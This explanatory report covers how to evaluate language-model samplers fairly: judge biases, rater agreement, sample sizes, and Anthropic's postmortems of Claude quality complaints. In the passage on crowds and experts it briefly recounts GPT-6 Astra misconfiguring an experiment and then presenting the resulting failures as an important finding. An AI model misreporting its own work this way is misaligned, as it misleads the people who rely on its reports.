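Removing names does not blind judges who can recognise the method from its output. GPT-4 sometimes opened with a phrase such as "Here is the rewritten version:", which would have identified it at once. Haverals and Martin deleted these openings, but other signs are harder to remove. One method may write longer answers or use more bullet points, a high temperature may produce odd words, and a strong guidance scale produces vivid colours. Blinding is least reliable for the developer, who most needs it, because the developer knows these signs best.

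If judges recognise the source in only some comparisons, the result is still biased, but by less. For example, if recognition raises the favoured method's win rate by seven percentage points, and judges recognise the source in half of the comparisons, two equally good methods will come out at 53.5% to 46.5%.

Researchers can test whether outputs reveal their source by asking people to guess which one came from the new method. Random guessing would get 61 or more out of 100 right less than 2% of the time. But raters who have just picked the better story may guess that it came from the new method, and if that method is better, they will often be right without recognising its output. It is safer to ask people who haven't rated the outputs, after showing them a few labelled examples.

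An evaluator can delete stock openings and make formatting uniform, but length is part of the output. Cutting every story to 300 words would hide which sampler writes longer ones, but it would also remove endings that readers might have liked or hated.

### Position bias and swapping the order

An LLM judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which output comes first in its prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs shown in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models and models that reason before answering generally had less bias. But the gap was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a judge's model family doesn't reliably predict its bias.

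A judge that picks the first answer about 50% of the time overall can still give many unstable verdicts, if it favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Counting the verdicts that change when the answers are swapped reveals this. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, eight judges changed their verdicts 31% of the time on average, and the most stable judge did so 24% of the time. Instability can be worse with long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that on one dataset GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs.

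The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders 273 times, and whichever came first 27 times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and 1. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test, GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction calculated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

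The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise records a tie. Suppose a judge decides 70% of pairs on their merits and always picks the second output in the rest. If two samplers are equally good and the new one always comes second, it wins 65% of pairs (35% on merit and 30% because of its position). With both orders, each sampler wins 35% and the remaining 30% are ties, so the false lead disappears. If the new sampler is better in 60% of the pairs decided on merit, it wins 42% of all pairs, loses 28% and ties 30%.

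Swapping the order of the outputs removes position bias but leaves fewer usable verdicts, especially when the two outputs are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for how easily students would understand them, and found position bias mainly in pairs of similar difficulty. Two reasonable samplers at temperature 1 will produce mostly close pairs, so a test comparing them needs more prompts to make up for the ties.

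Some verdicts also change by chance when the order is swapped. A judge that picks at random on 30% of pairs will give different verdicts on half of those, or 15% of all pairs, even if it sees them twice in the same order. Repeating the comparison without swapping the order shows how much of the inconsistency is unrelated to position.

### Length bias

Length bias is a preference for the longer output beyond what its content justifies. *Reliability without Validity* measures it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. But a longer answer may win because it explains more, so the correlation also includes legitimate preferences. A cleaner test is to pad an answer with repetition and see whether the judge then prefers it.

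A simple adjustment is to split the comparisons by which output is longer. In this invented example, the two samplers are equally good, but the new one usually writes more and the judge picks the longer story 60% of the time:

| Which story is longer | Comparisons | Wins for the new sampler |
|---|---|---|
| The new sampler's | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| The old sampler's | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All | 200 | 110 (55%) |

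The raw win rate is 55%. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 50%, so length explains the entire lead. A regression adjusts for length more finely by estimating the win rate for stories of equal length.

The adjustment is misleading if the method helps by making the output longer. A sampler that stops stories from breaking off before the ending will produce longer and better stories, and adjusting for length would remove some of that real gain. It is best to report the win rate with and without the adjustment. If the lead remains after the adjustment, length was not the reason for it, but if the lead disappears, human readers have to decide whether the extra words were worth having.

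### Preference for one's own output

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to choose its own output over an equally good or better one. It is hard to measure because a strong model often does write the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that most earlier studies used subjective tasks, where nobody could say which answer was better.

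Even when we know which answer is better, a judge's vote for its own inferior answer doesn't prove self-preference, because a judge that can't tell the two apart in quality will sometimes pick its own by accident. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge had written the inferior answer and replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the votes the judge gives its own answer beyond those it gives the replacement count as self-preference.

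The control changed the picture considerably. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Their figures for AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests, include six sizes of the same model:

| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
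|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model was practically guessing. The largest made far fewer mistakes in its own favour, but it voted for its own inferior answers about twice as often as for other models' (22.3% against 10.4%). This trend makes the overall result less reassuring about today's judges, which are much more capable. The trend could also arise because the control treats all inferior answers as equal, when a 32-billion-parameter model's losing answers may be better than its rivals'.

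Other evidence is mixed. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that models consistently preferred résumés they had written over those written by people or other models, even when the quality of the content was controlled for. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts, and found little or no self-preference. A program confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that the correction fixed it. The results may differ because judging a résumé depends on taste, whereas a program can check whether a draft follows an instruction.

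A judge can respond to a label and to a writing style at the same time, so self-preference is compatible with the label experiments, in which models favoured text marked as human. Hiding the labels removes that label bias, but not any bias towards familiar prose.

Comparisons of samplers are partly protected from a judge's bias toward particular models, because both outputs normally come from the same model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* relied on this when it compared different set-ups of GPT-5.1. Some bias may remain if the judge prefers text it finds probable, since a stricter sampler produces more of it. A judge from another model family is a useful check, and human readers are a better one.

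### A blinded study of stories

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, asked whether models write worse stories when they receive the requirements one at a time. Their procedure would need little change to test samplers. They fixed 160 story tasks before generating the stories they would evaluate, then gave each task to six models twice, once as a complete brief and once spread over five to nine messages. This produced 960 pairs of stories in which only the delivery of the brief varied.

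Three people independently read the same 50 pairs of stories. For each pair, they saw the full brief, a checklist of its requirements and the two stories, marked A and B in random order. The researchers hid which model had written the stories, how it had received the brief, the automated judge's scores and the other readers' opinions. Each reader rated both stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

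On average, readers scored stories from the complete brief 0.53 points higher for structure (95% interval 0.31 to 0.74). Using the readers' average scores, these stories scored higher in 35 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in five. For originality, they scored only 0.19 points higher, with an interval that just included zero, and the automated judge rated the other stories slightly higher.

The readers were unpaid volunteers. The 50 pairs combine a first batch of 20 with a later batch of 30, and adding data can inflate a result if the early scores influence the decision to continue. The difference in structure is too large for this to explain, but anyone trying to detect a small gain should fix the number of pairs in advance.

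### How much raters agree

The three readers gave identical scores only 30 to 39% of the time, depending on the quality being scored. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for craft, 0.20 for structure and 0.04 for originality. Zhang and colleagues' crowdworkers had agreed about as weakly on short continuations.

Averaging several readers helps. If α is the reliability of one reader, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of k readers:

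kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.20, the average rating from three readers has a reliability of 0.43, and reaching 0.80 takes 16 readers. With an alpha of 0.04, it takes about 100. Testing a claim that a sampler makes stories more original may therefore take far more readers than testing a claim that it makes them more coherent. If readers disagree because their tastes differ, the average also describes only the kind of people who took part.

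Singh and colleagues could still detect the difference in structure because they compared two groups of stories. Errors in single ratings partly cancel out over 50 pairs, so a study can compare methods well even if its rating of any one story is unreliable.

### Crowds and experts

Crowdworkers are cheap enough to hire in large numbers, and for ordinary stories they resemble the audience. Their weakness is inattention, as when min-p's first raters gave high marks to garbled text. They may also miss faults that take training to see. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who had never run such an experiment could easily have rated that report highly.

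The right choice of judges depends on the claim. If a developer says that people will enjoy the stories more, ordinary readers are the right judges, and an expert's dislike doesn't refute the claim. If the claim is that the writing has better craft, or that a technical report is sound, crowd ratings are a proxy metric. Haverals and Martin cite a study in which readers who didn't know the source preferred AI-generated poems to those of acclaimed poets. That result is about the readers' enjoyment, and critics might judge the same poems differently. Giving ordinary readers and experts some of the same blinded pairs would show whether the choice of judges matters for a particular claim.

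### Single scores and choices between two

Some readers score more strictly than others. Suppose three readers give story A scores of 5, 4 and 3 and story B scores of 4, 3 and 2. They disagree about how good each story is, but they all prefer A by one point. Asking readers to choose between two outputs avoids this problem. Having the same readers score both outputs and taking the difference, as Singh and colleagues did, also avoids it and shows the size of the gap.

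Choosing between two outputs is quicker than scoring them and can reveal differences too small to change a score on a five-point scale. But a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one unless raters can mark how sure they are, and preferences among three or more methods may form a cycle. A choice also can't show that both outputs were bad.

Singh and colleagues also asked readers to choose between stories, using 30 other pairs with one reader per pair. An LLM judge making the same choices agreed with the reader on which story followed the brief better in 63% of pairs, but on which was better written in only 40%. The judge was more consistent about writing quality, though, keeping its verdict 83% of the time when the order of the stories was swapped, compared with 77% for following the brief. Some of the disagreement must come from the readers, since one person's choice is unreliable,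 and several readers per pair would have shown how much.

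## Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026: users noticed what tests missed

In most of the earlier cases, people believed that outputs had improved, but careful testing found a smaller gain or none. In August 2025, by contrast, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to say that its answers had got worse. In March 2026, others said the same of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's tests had not shown a serious decline, but when it investigated, it found real problems both times.

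### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the first wave of complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Active in 2025 | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to early September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Rare tokens got high probabilities | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
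| Likely tokens dropped out | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made this misrouting much more common, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

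Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The share also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% among customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. An English answer might then contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

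### How the likeliest token went missing

The third fault was in the sampler. Claude's software uses top-p, usually with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so it has to rank tokens by probability. Ranking is slow for a large model because its calculations are spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used an approximate version of top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones, which should hardly affect the text. But for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), the operation returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

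If the software left out "hot" in the soup example, rescaling the other probabilities would give "cold" 50%, "good" 32%, "salty" 12% and "purple" 6%. Most of the resulting sentences would still make sense. The damage is worse where one token has nearly all the probability. In the sentence about rainbows, "light" had a probability of 98.3%, so without it the software would have to choose among tokens that together had only 1.7%. Program code has many positions like this, where only one token is correct.

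The fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token even at a temperature of 0. They later traced this to rounding. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps could then give different tokens the highest probability.

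A simplified example shows how a token can disappear this way. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.3015, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.3008. One step finds the maximum probability in 32 bits and gets 0.3015. The next step keeps only tokens that reach this maximum, but it uses their 16-bit probabilities. The software discards the top token because 0.3008 is less than 0.3015.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for the rounding problem. On 26 August 2025 they deployed new sampling code meant to fix the problem, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had also been masking a separate fault in approximate top-k, which began to affect users once it was removed.

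This fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. A user who posted a bad answer could easily have heard from others that the prompt worked for them.

Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the problem as resolved on 9 September. But Anthropic then noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched the same fault, and undid the change for that model on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. They also replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which made the system slightly less efficient.

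### Why a 2% fault barely moves an average

Suppose a fault hits 2% of requests at random, inserting a Thai word into each affected answer and cutting the accuracy of those answers from 80% to 40%. Average accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so nobody would notice a drop of 0.8 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 39,000 questions for each version of the software, by the formula given earlier for comparing training methods. Even if the fault made every affected answer wrong, it would take about 9,800.

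Users would notice much sooner. Someone who sends 50 requests a day has a 64% chance of seeing the fault on any given day, and a 99% chance over five days. If 10,000 people use the model that much, they receive about 10,000 faulty answers a day.

How strongly one of these answers points to the fault depends on the symptom. A wrong answer is weak evidence, because 20.8% of answers are wrong with the fault and 20% without it, a likelihood ratio of 1.04 to 1. A Thai word is much stronger evidence. If a healthy system puts one in only one in a million English answers, a single unselected example favours the fault by 20,000 to 1. Even if someone had picked the example from a thousand answers, it would still be good evidence, because the chance of a healthy system producing a Thai word anywhere in a thousand answers is only about 0.1%.

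A developer who knows the symptom can also detect the fault with a few hundred requests by counting Thai words, whereas measuring accuracy takes tens of thousands. If the fault affects 2% of responses, 150 requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one Thai word. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to the tests it runs before deploying software.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether a fault affects many people slightly or a few people badly. If 1,000 people send 50 requests each, a fault that affects 2% of requests will produce 1,000 bad responses. If these were spread at random, about 640 people would get at least one, and most of them would get only one or two. But if every follow-up message returned to the same faulty server, all 1,000 could go to 20 people, who would get nothing but bad responses, while the other 980 saw no problem.

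### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before deploying a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try some examples by hand, and released the change to a small group first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty line, get an error message and correct it, so the task still counts as solved on the benchmark even though the session was slower and clumsier for the user.

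Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it didn't immediately link them to that day's change in server loads. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

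The company promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought this missed the point. He was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check that small pieces of code each give the right result.

Hearn's criticism is fair for the top-k fault, because that operation has an exact right answer. Software can sort the same probabilities in full and check whether the top token is missing, without any benchmark or judge of quality. Theorem Labs, introducing its own testing technique, argues that tests generated from the operation's specification would have caught the fault. But a unit test that ran the operation on its own might have passed, because the fault depended on the batch size and neighbouring operations.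 The test would have had to cover many configurations, preferably on the same chips that served customers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints of 2026 had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces them to three changes in the software around the model, each affecting different users at different times.

The first was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. High effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had found medium effort slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The program told users about the change, and they could switch back, but most kept the new default. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic restored high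 effort on 7 April. Its tests had detected the decline, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each change to a program. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that the session would be quicker and cheaper to resume. A mistake in the code repeated the clearing at every later turn of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

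This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A benchmark that starts every task in a new session would never trigger it, because no session sits idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers, and one of them did so even when the engineers tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

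The third was a prompt instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April, together with the new model Opus 4.7. It limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

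The 3% figure is less certain than it sounds. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, how large they were or whether the drop is in percentage points. Suppose each had 500 questions and the model scored about 80%. Two independent runs would then show a drop of at least three points by chance about 12% of the time. With ten such evaluations, there would be a 71% chance of seeing at least one such drop. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in both models. Removing one line of a prompt is also a small change, so Anthropic didn't need to be sure before making it.

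Of the three changes, only the lower default effort could have caused the complaints of early March. The reasoning bug can't explain complaints made before 26 March, and the prompt was in use for only four days and had nothing to do with the March complaints.

### A benchmark fall from 83.3% to 68.3%

On 12 April BridgeMind, the company behind the coding benchmark BridgeBench, said it had proved that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed" (deliberately weakened). The model's accuracy on a test of hallucinations had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, and its rank from second to tenth. The post spread widely. It looked like better evidence than the usual complaints because it gave two measurements, supposedly of the same thing.

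*Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Paul Calcraft, who called the comparison "incredibly bad science". The earlier score came from six tasks and the new one from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the model's score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from a single detail the model made up, and BridgeMind hadn't repeated the runs.

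Calcraft's figures allow a rough calculation of what the new tasks did to the score. If all 30 tasks count equally and 68.3% is on the same scale as the shared scores, the 24 new tasks averaged 64.0%. With the old score of 87.6% on the six shared tasks and 64.0% on the others, the total would have been 68.7%. The decline on the shared tasks therefore accounts for only 0.4 points of the announced fall. (The scales may differ, because the earlier test should have given one score for its six tasks, and the exchange contains both 83.3% and 87.6%.)

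The comparison doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was unchanged. Nobody had run the 24 new tasks a week earlier, so the model could have become worse at them without anyone knowing. To find out, BridgeMind would have had to run the same tasks several times on both dates.

By Anthropic's dates, none of its three changes was in force on 12 April. Anthropic had raised the default effort again on 7 April and fixed the reasoning bug on 10 April, and it didn't introduce the new prompt until 16 April. So even if the post's readers were right that Claude Code had recently got worse, they could have been wrong to treat this benchmark as evidence of it.

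### 234,760 actions from one user's logs

A GitHub user had meanwhile published a much more detailed complaint. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The sessions contained 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file). News outlets credited the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, but according to a note at the top, Claude produced it from the user's data.

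| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are large changes in behaviour that matters to programmers, and the number of actions makes chance an unlikely explanation. The logs show that Claude Code worked differently for this user in March than in early February, but they can't show why, because the user's work changed too. The user went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a system in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in early March.

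The first period is also a weak baseline. In the first column, 72 edits make up 6.2% of the total, which implies only about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 15,000 in the last column. Files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in one week of that first period to 6.3 in the next, although the analysis counts both weeks as good.

The user also wrote a script to catch phrases such as "should I continue?" and make Claude carry on working. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the user had added each phrase after an incident in which Claude tried to stop too early, so the list was bound to match the bad sessions best. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have made the comparison fairer, and so would a second list drawn from the early sessions.

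The analysis also infers that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. Before 8 March, its measure of reasoning length varied 2.6-fold across the hours of the day, and afterwards it varied 8.8-fold. The highest hourly figure in the later period comes from 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest from 50. Without those two hours, the later variation is also 2.6-fold.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. The analysis had linked the decline to a setting that removed Claude's reasoning from the stored logs, and Cherny explained that this setting only hid the reasoning from view. For the earlier fall in reasoning length, he pointed to the lower default effort and to adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason.

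Adaptive thinking fits the timing better than anything in the April postmortem, since the number of files read per edit had dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February. The analysis's author replied that the problems persisted with adaptive thinking off and effort at its maximum. Cherny later read five transcripts from another user and reported that the effort setting had been high throughout, but Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details. This suggests a further cause that the postmortem doesn't list, though five transcripts chosen because they were bad can't show how often it happened.

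### How much depends on Anthropic's word

Information about the causes, dates and shares of requests affected in both episodes comes almost entirely from Anthropic, because outsiders can't inspect its servers. Favourable commentary adds little independent evidence. For example, Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", but he was summarising the company's own findings.

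Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it had weakened its models to save money, and it denied this both times. Before the April postmortem, Cherny answered claims of secret degradation with "This is false," according to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*. His denial may well be true, since Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting and the other two problems look like mistakes. But people who had noticed a real decline thought he was denying that there had been any decline, and Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit".

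The technical detail makes the accounts more credible. Anthropic admitted embarrassing mistakes and gave the engineers responsible for the TPU compiler a short program they could run themselves to reproduce the top-k fault. There is no such check on the figures of 16% of requests and a 3% drop.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) offers only weak outside support for Anthropic's diagnosis. It describes a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, and InfoQ treats the reported improvement as validating the diagnosis. But the script changed several things at once, and InfoQ mentions no comparison with sessions that ran without it.

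### From a complaint to a test

In April, Anthropic said users had made it possible to find and fix the problems by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. Users could notice these problems because they used Claude in far more ways than any test covered, including returning to a session after a break.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of a problem's size. It rises with the number of users and the attention complaints receive, and people who have read that Claude is worse may blame an ordinary mistake on a supposed decline. Complaints are also poor evidence of the cause. A user who says "Claude seems less intelligent" may be seeing the effects of a lower effort setting, lost reasoning, a restrictive prompt or harder tasks.

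Two cases in which users were right also don't show how often such complaints are right. Developers may publish a postmortem when they find a fault, but they seldom have a reason to write about an investigation that found nothing. In both years, Anthropic had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation in feedback.

Specific complaints are the most useful because they suggest what to test. Suppose several users say that Claude forgets its plans after a break. A tester could start 200 sessions with the same set of tasks, have Claude choose an approach in each, and resume half at random after five minutes and the rest after two hours. After several more turns in each session, the tester would count how often Claude had contradicted its earlier choice. The two groups would differ only in the length of the break, so a clear gap between them would confirm the complaint and measure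 the effect. To test whether clearing old reasoning was the cause, the tester could rerun the long-break sessions with that clearing switched off.

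## How to compare two samplers fairly, step by step

Suppose a developer says that a new sampler produces better short stories than temperature sampling. Testing that claim fairly mostly means making decisions early, before anyone knows which choice would favour which method. The following design uses one open model and paid readers. With small changes, it would also work for a prompt trick or an image method.

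### The claim and the smallest difference that matters

The claim that the new sampler is "better" has to be specific enough that it could turn out false. Here, the claim is that ordinary readers, shown one story from each sampler for the same request, will prefer the new sampler's story more than half the time.

The testers also choose the smallest win rate they would care about, say 55%, or 11 wins for every 9 losses. That might be enough if the sampler added no cost, but if it doubled the cost of each story, they might want 65%.

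They then write down the claim, the prompts, the number of comparisons, the rule for ties and the analysis, and publish this plan before generating any test stories. This is called preregistration. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list it among the defences against 44 ways of inflating results, and note that an evaluation is easier to preregister than the design of a model.

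*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how much various speed-ups harm a language model's answers. Its analysis script contained a prediction for every method before the model generated anything. For two methods that skip almost half of the model's layers, the predicted losses were 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. The measured losses were 1.07 and 1.67, and anyone who opens the script can compare them with the predictions.

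### How many comparisons

Power is the chance that a study gives a statistically significant result when the claimed effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, a true win rate of p requires about this many independent comparisons:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons | Comparisons at five per prompt | Prompts |
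|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,720 | 344 |
| 60% | 195 | 430 | 86 |
| 70% | 47 | 105 | 21 |

Calculations like this are fairly accurate on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated the required number of questions for three pairs of models, then drew that many questions at random 1,000 times for each pair. The test detected the known difference in 79.6% to 82.7% of the draws.

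The right-hand columns are larger because five comparisons on one prompt are not independent. If the new sampler is good at dialogue, it will tend to win all five on a prompt that calls for dialogue. With m comparisons per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3 this is 2.2, so 780 comparisons become about 1,720, spread over 344 prompts.

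One comparison on each of 780 prompts would give the same power with less than half the reading, so that design is better when prompts are plentiful. Five comparisons per prompt is suitable when there are fewer prompts, and it also shows how much a method's stories for the same prompt vary. Even with unlimited comparisons per prompt, the study would need about 234 prompts.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The study would need 219 prompts at 0.1 and 468 at 0.5. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that correlation within prompts made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena. But nearly every prompt in those data occurs only once for a given pair of models, so the correlation could not show up, and the finding doesn't justify ignoring it here.

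Lee recommends estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, then using that estimate to calculate the size of the full study. In Lee's example, a pilot win rate of 56% in 50 judgements means that the full study needs 731 judgements for 90% power. But 50 judgements have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could be 70%, which would need only 66 judgements, or below 50%. A pilot is more useful for learning how often readers see no difference and how long they take.

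It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest difference that matters. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether medical language models favour their own answers, did this. It calculated that it needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, then used 620 questions in one part and 200 scenarios in the other.

### Drawing the prompts

The testers take a public collection of, say, 5,000 story requests. They remove duplicates and anything that doesn't ask for a story, then have a computer draw 404 at random, 60 for tuning and 344 for the test. The result will apply to requests like those in the collection, whereas prompts that a developer picked by hand don't represent any particular population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population, so the error bars describe how far the score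 might move with a different sample.

Variants of one request should count as a single prompt. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large.

Lee suggests that testers with a small budget use a curated set of prompts, because people's preferences on such sets tend to be clearer. The evidence is mixed. In Lee's table, preferences typically differed from an even split by 28.5 points on the curated benchmark MT-Bench and by 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, though the two involve different pairs of models. Choosing prompts on which the samplers differ most would also change the claim being tested, since users don't choose their requests that way.

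### Tuning both methods

Each method gets 12 settings. For temperature sampling, these are the temperatures from 0.5 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1. For the new sampler, they might be four temperatures combined with three values of its own parameter. The equal number matters because a method's best score tends to rise with the number of settings tried, as the min-p dispute showed.

An LLM judge can do this part by comparing each setting's stories for the 60 tuning prompts with those from one reference setting. The testers choose each method's best setting from those that reach a minimum diversity fixed in advance, so that neither method can win by giving up diversity.

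With only 60 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 13 points. Luck will therefore inflate the best setting's score, and the testers shouldn't report it as a result. They score both chosen settings again on the 344 fresh prompts, which weren't used to choose them.

Leech and colleagues say that researchers have to tune a baseline and their own method by a similar amount, but that "similar" is hard to define. Trying twelve settings for each sampler is a crude definition, because a developer who has spent months on the new sampler already knows which of its settings are worth trying. Nobody can spend the same months working on the baseline for the sake of the comparison.

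### Whether one best setting exists

Tuning a single temperature assumes that one temperature suits every prompt. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on other kinds of task in *The End of Manual Decoding*. In their system, AutoDeco, small networks added to a language model choose a temperature and a top-p value for every token. For comparison, they looked for the best fixed setting on each benchmark. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model did best at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but at temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.6 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

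AutoDeco's scores were within one point of the best fixed setting on every benchmark. The fixed settings had an unfair advantage because Wang and colleagues chose them using the test questions, as they state. They also chose the temperature first and top-p second, so they may have missed a better combination. Still, within a single task, choosing new settings for every token gained little or nothing over one well-chosen setting, and its main benefit was that nobody had to do the tuning.

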